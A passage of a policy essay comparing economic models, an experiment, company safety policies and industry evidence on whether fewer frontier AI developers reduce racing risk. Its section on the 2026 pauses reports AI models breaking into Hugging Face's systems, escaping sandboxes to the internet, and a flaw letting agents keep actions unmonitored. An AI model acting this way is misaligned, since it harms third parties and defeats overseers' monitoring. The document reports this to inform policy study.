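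### Sharing out a fixed pool of resources

A year later, Polborn and two colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with different assumptions in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). In the 2025 model, the only drawback of tighter restrictions is lost competitive strength. In the 2026 model, firms must divide scarce resources between safety and speed as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Speed raises a firm's chance of building AGI first, and safety lowers the chance that AGI will bring disaster.

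If the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. This is the clearest support among the new models for the claim that a small field is safer, but it assumes that total resources are fixed. A merger roughly fits that assumption, because the merged company keeps the chips and staff of both. Licensing fits it only if the licensed developers take over the resources the excluded ones would have used. Otherwise the total shrinks, which has its own effect on risk.

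Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off on average. Below that size, firms expect to gain from AGI. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it joined the race, so the firm may as well join and hope to win. Firms in this position would benefit from a rule that held all of them back, which may be one reason companies ask for regulation while investing billions in the technology.

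Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of disaster depends on the critical size. In a field below that size, extra resources can lower the risk, because firms spend some of them on safety, while in a field above it they raise the risk. A cap on computing power could therefore make a small field more dangerous. UChicago Harris quotes Dziuda as favouring a mix of policies that limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they have room for both safety and new capabilities.

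That is close to the argument some supporters of licensing make for a small field. But in the same model, an additional developer can help. A public project that put safety ahead of speed could give private firms a reason to be more careful too. The effect of a new entrant depends on its priorities, so a rule that limited the number of developers regardless of their behaviour could exclude a useful one.

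### What a lab gains by hurrying

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer has its own computing power, so an extra developer adds to the total. Each divides its computing power between customers, safety research and research on more capable AI. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and the developer chooses how much goes to capability research.

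Hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe can happen. It rises with a model's capability and with the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge builds up. The cumulative hazard H is the hazard summed over the whole period, and the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A lab considering one more month of delay has to weigh V, the amount by which that month lowers H, against what it loses by waiting.

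Suppose N labs are level and one of them considers arriving a month later than the others:

- Gan assumes that each lab produces 1/N of the industry's hazard, so the delay lowers the total by V/N.
- The lab's profits arrive a month later, which at a monthly discount rate r costs it a fraction r of their value.
- The lab is less likely to win the prize for commercial leadership.

How much a lab loses by delaying depends on how much arriving early improves its chance of winning. Let Π be the prize, and B what each surviving lab keeps whoever wins. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ. If all N labs start level, a month's delay lowers a lab's 1/N chance of winning by about κ(N − 1)/N². As a share of everything the lab has at stake, Π/N + B, the loss is about κ(N − 1)π/N, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of what the whole industry has at stake.

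The lab accepts the delay only if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives the hurdle that V has to clear:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

If a common rule delays every lab by a month, the industry still gets the full V and no lab's odds of winning change. The only loss is from discounting, so the hurdle is just r.

With three labs, Gan sets r at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. A racing lab's hurdle is then about 8.3 percent a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. The prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of this, the part of the hazard that falls on other labs for 0.5, and ordinary discounting for 0.25.

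Adding labs raises both terms, because each lab bears a smaller share of the hazard it creates and has more rivals to take the prize from. The hurdle is 5.0 percent for two labs, 8.3 percent for three and 10.6 percent for four. With one lab (N = 1), it drops to r, so that lab would go as slowly as a common rule would require.

### The risk with two, three and five labs

Gan worked out what these hurdles imply for an illustrative takeoff period.

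| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule that delays completion by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

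The 75 percent figure is an assumption that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose κ so that three labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. The other rows show how the risk changes from that baseline.

Going from three labs to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points. That is nearly a third of the 69-point reduction from an unlimited common rule, and almost as much as the reduction from a common rule that allows a delay of up to a year. But going from five labs to four changes nothing, because the labs in both cases already spend all the computing power they can on capability research, and going from five to three lowers the risk by only six points. As in the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model, a modest reduction in the number of labs doesn't help much when there are many.

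The unlimited common rule is an extreme case. Capability research gets only 0.06 percent of computing power and almost stops. The takeoff finishes only because computing power doubles every six months in the model, making it nearly 3,000 times larger after 69 months. In Gan's model, labs also ignore the revenue they earn from customers along the way, and no foreign lab speeds ahead while they wait. The row for a delay of up to a year is a better guide to what a real rule might do. In that row, the chance of catastrophe is still almost even.

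The lower figure for two labs also depends on the assumption that a fixed amount of hazard is divided among the labs, so each of five labs is less dangerous than each of three at the same speed. Gan assumes this to isolate the effect of competition on incentives, but he also tries making each lab equally dangerous however many there are. The hurdle then no longer rises steadily with the number of labs. With a prize worth 3B, it is 7.5 percent for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five.

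The prize term in this version has the same form as the temptation in Polborn's model. When the prize is worth three times what a lab stands to lose, the term also peaks at three labs, and each lab would race at the same speed whether there were two or five. But five labs would create two and a half times as much hazard as two, because each lab adds its own. In Gan's calculations for one to five labs, total risk rises with every lab added, although he notes that this isn't a general theorem.

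An extra developer can therefore make the others race more or less hard, and it adds one more place where a catastrophe could start. Polborn leaves out that added danger, so his conclusion that extra rivals help doesn't carry over to a field where developers can fail independently.

### If only one lab slows down

Gan also calculated what happens when only one of three labs cuts capability research to 0.06 percent of its computing power, as it would under the common rule. The other two, free to respond, cut back too, but only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is about 27 percent of the reduction when the same limit applies to all three. Milder restraint by one lab achieves a similar proportion. If one lab cuts back to 10 percent, the risk falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do.

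Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can gain by committing to slower, safer development. If its rivals believe the commitment, they slow down too, and everyone can end up better off. Gan's figures suggest that this response would help but would be much too weak to replace a rule for everyone.

The number of labs also affects how rivals respond when one lab slows down. Each rival becomes more likely to win, and whether it then speeds up or slows down depends on the size of the prize, Π, relative to B. Gan shows that, for a small slowdown from a level start, rivals slow down too if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2), where N is the number of labs. This is always true with two labs. The prize must be worth more than three times B with three labs, eight times with four, and fifteen times with five. Rivals in a large field are therefore more likely to speed up when one lab slows down,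 which is an argument for a small field even without any agreement among the labs.

A common rule that covers only safety spending reduces risk much less than one that also covers speed. If every lab has to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety research, up from 5 percent, the risk falls to about 54 percent. The labs respond by putting the remaining 75 percent into capability research, because each can now race at less risk. If a common rule also sets their speed, the risk is 4 percent. Gan therefore expects no slowdown from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026.

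In the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model, a minimum safety level would cap the risk, whatever the teams did in response. In Gan's model, labs only have to meet a spending requirement, and they can partly cancel its benefit by going faster. A regulator could prevent that by requiring labs to keep risk to a tolerable level, but would have to be able to measure the risk.

### How much depends on the assumed danger

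Gan repeated the calculation with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe for three racing labs instead of 75 percent. The common rule then lowers the risk by 21 points, to 3.8 percent, instead of by 69 points. A racing lab's hurdle is about 7 times that of the common rule, down from 33 times. Competition for the prize accounts for 44 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule, down from 65 percent. These shares come from removing the prize and the neglect of other labs' losses in turn, then averaging the results from the two possible orders.

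Gan's calculation stops working if the chance of catastrophe is below about 12 percent. Discounting and neglect of the harm to others would then be enough, without the prize, to make labs spend more than half their computing power on capability research. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates aren't conditional on a takeoff at full speed, so the figure for his scenario should be higher, but by an unknown amount. His estimates of the size of the effects are therefore of little use to someone who thinks the danger is small, although racing labs still go faster than a common rule would allow.

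### Publishing every finding

A common rule would slow down Gan's labs, and so would having every lab publish its capability findings immediately. All the labs would then work from the same frontier, so hurrying wouldn't improve any lab's chance of winning the prize. Each lab's research would also advance every other lab's models, so the shared hazard and the shared arrival date would change in the same proportion. Each lab would therefore weigh the whole hazard against the discounting, as under the common rule, and its hurdle would be r.

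That hurdle no longer depends on the number of labs, so in principle fifty labs that published everything would go as slowly as one. If the prize disappeared but the labs kept separate frontiers, three labs would still run a 12 percent risk, twice the risk under the common rule.

With the openness that Armstrong and colleagues found dangerous, teams can see how close their rivals are but can't use their discoveries. In Gan's case, publication lets the teams that are behind catch up.

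Gan lists reasons why real releases fall short of this ideal. A lab that publishes late keeps a head start, research it keeps private gives it a reason to speed up again, and foreign rivals can use the published findings. The hazard in his calculation represents only loss of control over AI, so it leaves out misuse of what the labs publish. The calculation also doesn't account for whether companies would keep paying for research they had to give away.

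### When two firms race for ever

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that can change their development speed at any moment and respond to each other. Each firm's speed ranges from 0, a pause, to 1, full speed. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the leading firm is at or below the threshold. When it is above the threshold, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can strike at any time.

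A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability increases and shrink at rate β as its rival's does, with α larger than β. If both firms race at full speed, their profits grow faster than if both keep to the safety threshold, by (1 − g)(α − β). The price is the disaster hazard. In the simplest case, the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, and the outcome depends on where it falls:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms prefer racing together to pacing together, and neither can commit to keeping to the threshold for ever.
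- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is.

The argument for the low range is that each firm can guarantee itself at least the value of joint racing by racing, whatever its rival does, so it won't accept less. Under a further condition on how heavily the firms discount the future, perpetual racing is the only possible outcome when they start level at the threshold, even if they can threaten and reward each other. A permanent race above the threshold almost certainly ends in disaster eventually. The firms accept this because they discount later profits and ignore the harm a disaster would do to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms took that harm into account.

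Removing competitors doesn't solve this problem, since two firms are enough to cause it. For example, if α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the firms always race when λ is below 0.5, and permanent racing isn't an equilibrium when λ is above 1. If safety research moves faster and g rises to 0.9, those boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research can therefore make restraint possible without changing the number of firms.

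In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a hazard equivalent to a constant 0.9, in which the leader starts at the safety threshold with a small lead. If its rival will race regardless, the leader gets 0.3448 per unit of its current profit flow by racing, and 0.3396 by keeping to the threshold until its rival catches up and then racing. Slowing down alone lowers its payoff by only about 1.5 percent, but that is enough to make it race. Two level firms that paced together would get 0.4, so both would prefer that outcome if they could rely on each other.

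The lead matters because the leader has to give it up to pause. The leader does so only if it isn't too far beyond the safety threshold. If it is, safety would take too long to catch up, and the leader would be in danger throughout the pause because the risk from existing models would remain. It may therefore keep racing even against a rival that would cooperate.

### Hidden capabilities

Companies often use an AI model internally before releasing it, and Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to their model. Each firm sees its rival's capability only after a lag L, so a firm that abandons joint pacing can race unnoticed for that long and build a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps. For hazards in the middle range, the firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. In the low range they cannot sustain it however short the lag is, and in the high range they can sustain it at any lag.

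The limit on the lag can be very strict. With the values above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, pacing can be sustained with a lag of up to about 0.61 units of the model's time. With a hazard of 0.6, the limit falls to about 0.09. Firms that consider the technology less dangerous would therefore need to learn much sooner what their rivals were doing.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, unlike in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's, information is useful because a firm can respond to it. If a firm can see a rival speed up and immediately do the same, the rival has less to gain from speeding up. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms might benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through an embedded evaluator. Their model has only two firms, so it doesn't show whether having more firms to watch would shorten the lag they could tolerate.

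### What survives a change of assumptions

The table compares the models with that of Armstrong and colleagues. A dash means that a model's main results don't address the point.

| Model | Number of developers | Lead | Information | Common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | More are usually worse, with an exception when ability counts for a lot | A larger lead lets the leader be more careful | Knowing rivals' capabilities can raise risk | – |
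| Polborn | Two are worst if the prize is small, and further ones help | All choose equally loose restrictions | – | – |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | More are worse when they share a fixed pool of resources | – | – | Eases the pressure to trade safety for speed |
| Gan | More are worse in the calculated cases | Each month ahead improves the odds of the prize | Publishing all findings ends the race | Cuts risk far more than one lab's restraint |
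| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Two are enough for a perpetual race | A leader far above the safety threshold keeps racing | Hidden progress makes pacing harder | – |

In every model that allows the comparison, a single developer is more careful than two because it has nobody to beat. That result doesn't depend on the size of the prize or on how the models treat resources. But it supports having a single developer, and licensing schemes usually leave several.

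Whether risk rises as the field grows from two developers to many depends on the assumptions. More developers increase risk if they divide a fixed pool of resources or if each adds its own chance of an accident. They reduce it if the prize is small compared with the loss and the danger comes from a limit that applies to everyone. Frontier developers run separate models on separate systems, so separate accidents seem more realistic to me than a single shared limit, which favours the view that more developers mean more risk. The case that more developers also make each one race harder is weaker, because that result reverses in Gan's own model when the hazard per lab stays fixed.

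A common rule works in more of the cases because it removes the advantage of hurrying instead of relying on how rivals respond. The number of developers still matters if each adds its own hazard, since ten labs that obey a speed limit are then more dangerous than three. When the danger is smaller, both the rule's benefit and the firms' own reasons to slow down shrink. In Fudenberg and Koh's low range, two firms race because they prefer to, so a government that wanted to slow them down would have to impose a rule that neither would choose.

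In these models, learning that a rival is close can make a race more dangerous if developers choose their precautions once, but less dangerous if they can respond. Real developers can respond between one AI system and the next, but they would have little time to do so if one breakthrough could decide the race.

All these models also assume that developers understand the danger and act in their own best interests. Polborn's developers don't know where the dangerous level lies, but they agree on how likely each level is to be safe. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can both see the safety threshold. If real developers disagreed about the danger, the most optimistic one might set the pace, as the most eager one does in Polborn's model, and might not slow down if a rival warned it.

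## Do people and companies in fact cut safety when rivals press them?

Real people may misjudge a race or care about more than winning it, and companies can stop work or publish promises in ways that the race models leave out. A July 2026 experiment put people into a simple version of an AI race. OpenAI and Anthropic have both mentioned rivals in their safety policies, and both have held back training. Older industries also provide some evidence from markets with more or less competition.

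### An experiment with two companies in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Each person played a company racing a rival for "technological supremacy". The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, with an average age of 28.5. About 44 percent were South African and 11 percent Polish.

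The rules were as follows:

- In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same moment. Safe moves a player forward by one step and Unsafe by 1.5.
- Players also earn points in every round. Each gets 1 if both choose Safe and 2 if both choose Unsafe. If only one chooses Unsafe, that player gets 2.4 and the other gets 0.6.
- From the fifth round on, each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race lasts nine rounds on average.
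- The player with the most steps at the end wins 100 points, worth £2. Players who tie share the prize.
- A player who wins or ties may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

"Unsafe" therefore meant faster progress at some risk to the player's own winnings. Each pair played under one of the three maximums. The table shows a player's expected earnings in a nine-round race, calculated from these rules.

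| How the pair plays | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| One player chooses Unsafe once, the rival always chooses Safe (earnings of the first player) | 109 | 103 | 99 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, two players who always choose Unsafe earn slightly more than two who never do, so choosing it is hardly a mistake. At 60 or 90 percent, both would do far better if neither chose it. But one Unsafe move puts a player half a step ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize if the rival doesn't respond.

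From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time at the lowest risk level, 55.8 percent at the middle level (60 percent risk) and 56.4 percent at the highest (90 percent risk). Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but the players weren't. They also predicted that players who accepted riskier gambles in a separate task would choose Unsafe at a different rate, but found no such link.

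The researchers added the 10 percent condition later, after seeing that people weren't behaving as their original model predicted. Players in that condition chose Unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation, but the difference was only just statistically significant. The groups were also recruited at different times, and South Africans made up 69 percent of the players at the lowest risk level but 23 percent at the middle level. When the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between risk levels were no longer significant.

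### How players responded to their rivals

Fernández Domingos and Han found that the level of risk had little effect, so they looked for other patterns. The strongest predictor in their main analysis was the rival's last move. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe (the chance of choosing Unsafe divided by the chance of choosing Safe) were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. A player who would choose Unsafe half of the time after a Safe move by the rival would choose it about 70 percent of the time after an Unsafe one.

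A separate analysis that allowed for differences between pairs gave a smaller effect, which narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). The effect was in the direction one would expect if players were copying each other, but its size is uncertain.

The evidence for the paper's titular claim that falling behind drives unsafe choices is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of a lead cut a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who trailed were more likely to take risks. The p-value was 0.048 but rose to 0.113 when the researchers left out the player's first-round choice. After choosing Unsafe themselves, leaders were estimated to be slightly more likely than trailing players to choose it again. Across all rounds, being ahead or behind had no clear effect.

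The researchers also simulated populations of players in which successful strategies spread. At the lowest risk, always choosing Unsafe did best. At the highest risk, the best strategy was to start with Safe and then copy the rival's last move. Two players who both follow this strategy never choose Unsafe, so a large enough private risk could in principle keep both sides choosing Safe. But the real participants chose Unsafe more than half of the time even at the highest risk.

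Every race had exactly two players, so the experiment can't show whether people become less careful as the number of rivals grows. It also had no single-player race, so it doesn't show how much of the Unsafe play came from competition. Some players may have chosen Unsafe because it always earned more points in the current round.

A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risks, while in most race models a disaster hits everyone. Companies that can pass some of the harm on to others have less reason to be careful than these players had.

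If the copying effect is real, the number of rivals could still matter, because a larger field is more likely to include at least one rival that has just done something unsafe. But a two-player race can't show whether people respond as strongly to one reckless rival among nine as they do to their only rival.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Two companies have put a similar response in writing. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or release models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the GovAI research blog, that this older policy set out the safeguards required at each level of capability and committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't meet them.

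Anthropic (2026) replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0, which no longer promises a pause when the company lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Version 3.1, released in April, made only minor clarifications.

People disagree about how big a change this was. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. Critics reply that the old text read as an unconditional promise. A Wall Street Journal report attributed the change to competitive pressure. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi judges that explanation oversimplified but not wrong.

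Anthropic's condition depends on its lead, not on the number of competitors. Under that condition, Anthropic could pause if it were far ahead of twenty other developers, but it would have made no commitment to pause if a single rival were close behind. This resembles the version of the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model in which capabilities are public and the leader's care depends only on the gap to the runner-up. A licensing rule that removed weaker developers would therefore not restore the commitment.

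Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't release a model whose dangerous capabilities reach the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development. In April 2025, OpenAI added that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements".

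The clause requires OpenAI to first confirm that the risks have really changed, and to publicly acknowledge the adjustment. OpenAI must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and must keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause when it appeared. The obvious worry is that OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions.

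The clause still appeared to be in force in September 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and in August it said it was rewriting the document. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 update of the framework and applied it to class the new model Astra as the company's first at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The rewrite could drop or tighten the clause.

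Under OpenAI's rule, the number of rivals does matter, because a single careless one is enough to trigger it. Suppose each rival has a 10 percent chance of releasing a poorly protected high-risk system in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 19 percent with two rivals and 61 percent with nine. A smaller field would trigger the rule less often, but so would requiring safeguards of every developer, which would lower each rival's chance of such a release.

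Both policies show that the companies expect pressure from rivals and want room to respond to it, but neither proves that a company has weakened a safeguard. There is less evidence of actual cuts. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. Competition is a plausible reason, but the automated tests in the updated framework are another, since they would also make reviews quicker.

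### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, both companies held back training while several strong competitors carried on. OpenAI acted first, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and after OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached a critical level of cyber capability. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced changes to its safety practices on 18 August, including a two-week pause in part of its training.

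OpenAI also accepted a lasting increase in computing overhead of about 20 percent from its new monitoring, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Developers need computing power to compete, so a company that cared only about staying ahead would have been reluctant to use it this way.

The pause in September was broader: OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. According to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found unknown software flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool.

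According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, some of these weaknesses let agents escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI said it found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. It fixed the flaws, tightened network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

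It is hard to say whether competition shortened this pause. OpenAI said it restarted because the repairs were complete, but a company hurrying back because of its rivals would probably have given the same reason. Three weeks after the restart, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes. If outside assessors, rather than OpenAI, had decided when training could resume, it would be easier to tell whether OpenAI had spent enough time on the repairs.

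Anthropic held back for longer. Mynavi News reported in November 2026 that the company had postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. Pre-training is the first large stage of building a model. The news came with Dario Amodei's proposals for regulating every frontier developer, so the postponement may also have been meant to strengthen his case for a common rule, but it still delayed Anthropic's next model.

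These cases are evidence against a simple version of the race argument, in which no company in a crowded field can risk stopping. But both of OpenAI's pauses followed its own security failures, which could lead to lawsuits, lost customers and government action. The pauses show that a company may stop after an accident. A pause based on a forecast, before anything had gone wrong, would be better evidence that competition doesn't prevent caution.

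There is also no comparison case showing what the same companies would have done with only one distant competitor. They might have paused for months, or they might have felt less need to reassure anyone and not paused at all.

### Evidence from other industries

Other industries allow comparisons between markets with more and less competition. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), a paper on whether insurers can make companies more careful, reviews some of this research and distinguishes accidents that harm a company's customers from those that harm third parties. Cristian Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, although it didn't fund the research, and he argues for compulsory insurance for a few major AI developers.

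Pollution is the standard example of harm to third parties, and studies of it are the closest evidence on whether the number of companies matters. Farber and Martin found in 1986 that companies in more concentrated industries tended to invest more in controlling pollution. Later work, including a 2016 study of toxic releases by Simon and Prince, contradicted this finding. Trout concludes that there are too few studies to be confident either way, so even the direction of the effect is unsettled.

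Economic theory gives one reason why more rivals might mean less care. Safety research is largely a fixed cost, which a company pays once however many customers it has. Suppose a research project costs 100 and saves a company 1 in accident costs for each unit it sells. A company that sells 300 units gains 200 from the project. If three companies split the market equally, each breaks even by paying for the project, and if ten do, each loses 70. Companies could share the cost, but a company whose rivals can copy its findings for free has less reason to pay for them.

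Profit may affect safety more than the number of rivals does. Trout cites studies, including one of airlines, in which companies with low operating margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries. New rivals tend to lower margins, so the number of companies could affect safety through profits. But a company can be very profitable in a crowded market or close to failure with few rivals.

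How careful a company is also depends on what threatens it most. Trout describes a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which a company can go bankrupt from an accident or from poor sales. If accidents are the main threat, it may take more care than society needs, but if poor sales are, it spends too little on care. Trout thinks AI developers are in an "existential" race for market share, which would put them in the second group. Removing a few weak competitors wouldn't change that if each remaining company still believed that falling one model behind would bankrupt it.

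Apart from pressure from rivals, a company's size affects its incentive to prevent accidents. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so a small one has little reason to prevent an accident whose damage would far exceed its assets. Trout reports strong evidence of this effect in studies of environmental damage. This gives some support to having a few large developers instead of many small ones, although the damage from an AI catastrophe could exceed the assets of even the largest. Compulsory insurance could also encourage care without reducing the number of companies, since a careless developer would pay higher premiums.

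### When customers can see the difference

Competition can also make companies more careful. If customers can tell which products are safe and would themselves be harmed by dangerous ones, a company can win sales by being safer. Trout notes that this can push companies to spend more on safety than is efficient when their products are close substitutes. With less competition, companies can then become less careful, because they can save money by neglecting customers who have nowhere else to go.

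The benefit shrinks when customers can't judge safety. A good reputation can partly make up for this, but Trout cites models in which reputation works less well as the number of companies grows. Independent ratings can also help. Car insurers in the United States fund an institute that develops safety technology and publishes crash ratings, so buyers can compare the safety of cars without waiting for accidents.

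*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI. It models one developer that supplies a language model to several companies competing for customers, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies lose reputation or face penalties for such errors, and both they and the developer can pay for extra safety training.

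Tsoy finds that the competing companies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a company that cuts its accident costs can sell more, partly by taking sales from its rivals. Suppose two companies sell close substitutes (a similarity of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1) and have accident costs of 0.5 each. By his formulas, a company that cuts its costs to 0.4 raises its profit by about 0.025 and lowers its rival's by about 0.008, so nearly a third of its gain comes at the rival's expense.

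Having more companies would not necessarily lead to more investment in safety. In the same example, if access fees and the size of the market stay fixed, each company's gain from a small cut in accident costs is about 36 percent smaller with five companies than with two, and about 61 percent smaller with ten. This is because each company has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of safety training. Because of this fixed-cost problem, competition on safety could work best among a few strong rivals.

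In Tsoy's model, an AI developer may invest too little in safety because the companies that buy its AI keep part of the benefit. Frontier developers are in this position when they sell to other businesses. But Tsoy's main model has only one developer, so it doesn't show whether competition between developers would help. Requiring a minimum level of safety raises the modelled developer's investment in safety, but a strict minimum lowers its profits and could drive it out of the market.

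Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, which are the main concern of those who want fewer frontier developers. Many of these risks would fall on third parties, and customers might not notice them or might even prefer the more dangerous product. A garage that tests exhaust emissions, for example, could attract drivers by passing cars that ought to fail, because the people who breathe the fumes aren't its customers. The Hugging Face break-in was an accident of this type, since an unreleased model caused it and the victim was another company. Competition for customers gives a developer a reason to prevent its chatbot from giving bad advice, but a much weaker reason to prevent a break-in during testing, unless the publicity reduces its sales.

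### The number of rivals, their closeness or the prize

The evidence from AI is more about how close rivals are and how they behave than about how many there are. Anthropic's condition for a pause depends on its lead, and the players in the experiment responded most clearly to their rival's last move. The number of developers does matter under OpenAI's clause, but only because a larger field is more likely to include one that releases a dangerous system without safeguards.

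The experiment couldn't measure the effect of changing the prize, because every pair raced for the same 100 points. Fernández Domingos and Han summarise earlier contest experiments, in which people often took more risks when the winner got a larger share of the total reward, and also when their own chance of winning was low. The second finding suggests indirectly that the number of competitors matters, because each player's chance falls from one in two to one in ten when a contest between equals grows from two players to ten.

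Polborn's model predicts the opposite when the prize is small. In many contests, a competitor who would lose anyway risks little by gambling, so the results may not carry over to disasters that hit everyone.

Researchers could separate these explanations by running the same race with one, two, five and ten players, varying the prize, and making every accident harm the whole group. On the evidence so far, the pressures that seem to matter most are a close rival and a large prize for beating it. A licensing rule that left three evenly matched companies racing for the same market would keep both.

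## Is a small number of developers easier to inspect?

If companies in a small field still feel pressure to cut corners, outsiders have to be able to catch them. Part of the inspection work is easier with five companies than with twenty, but the rest depends on how many models, training runs and AI agents there are.

### What an inspection involves

An inspector has to find out who is training what, get access to models and records, test the models, read incident reports, and check that the company has fixed what went wrong. In July 2026 Illinois enacted the first US law to require yearly outside audits of large frontier developers. The evaluator METR has already assessed several companies with their consent.

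Finding the developers is the easiest step, at least if they obey the law. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, no large frontier developer may operate a frontier model in the state from 1 January 2027 without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The state will publish a list of the companies that file. The statement must name a company's owners and contacts, but the act doesn't list training runs among the required contents. Officials could therefore know whom to inspect without knowing what those companies are building.

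Getting access to a developer's materials is harder. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before the governor signed it, entitles auditors to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted copies of documents the company publishes. But to protect its secrets, the company may require auditors to read the materials on its premises and limit the notes they take.

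For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that the models write before they answer. SpaceXAI did not take part, so the exercise did not cover all of the leading American developers, even though there are few of them.

Every new model needs its own tests, because it may be able to do things its predecessor couldn't. Checking a company's safety reports also takes time. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers one section of one Anthropic report. Its evidence included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions.

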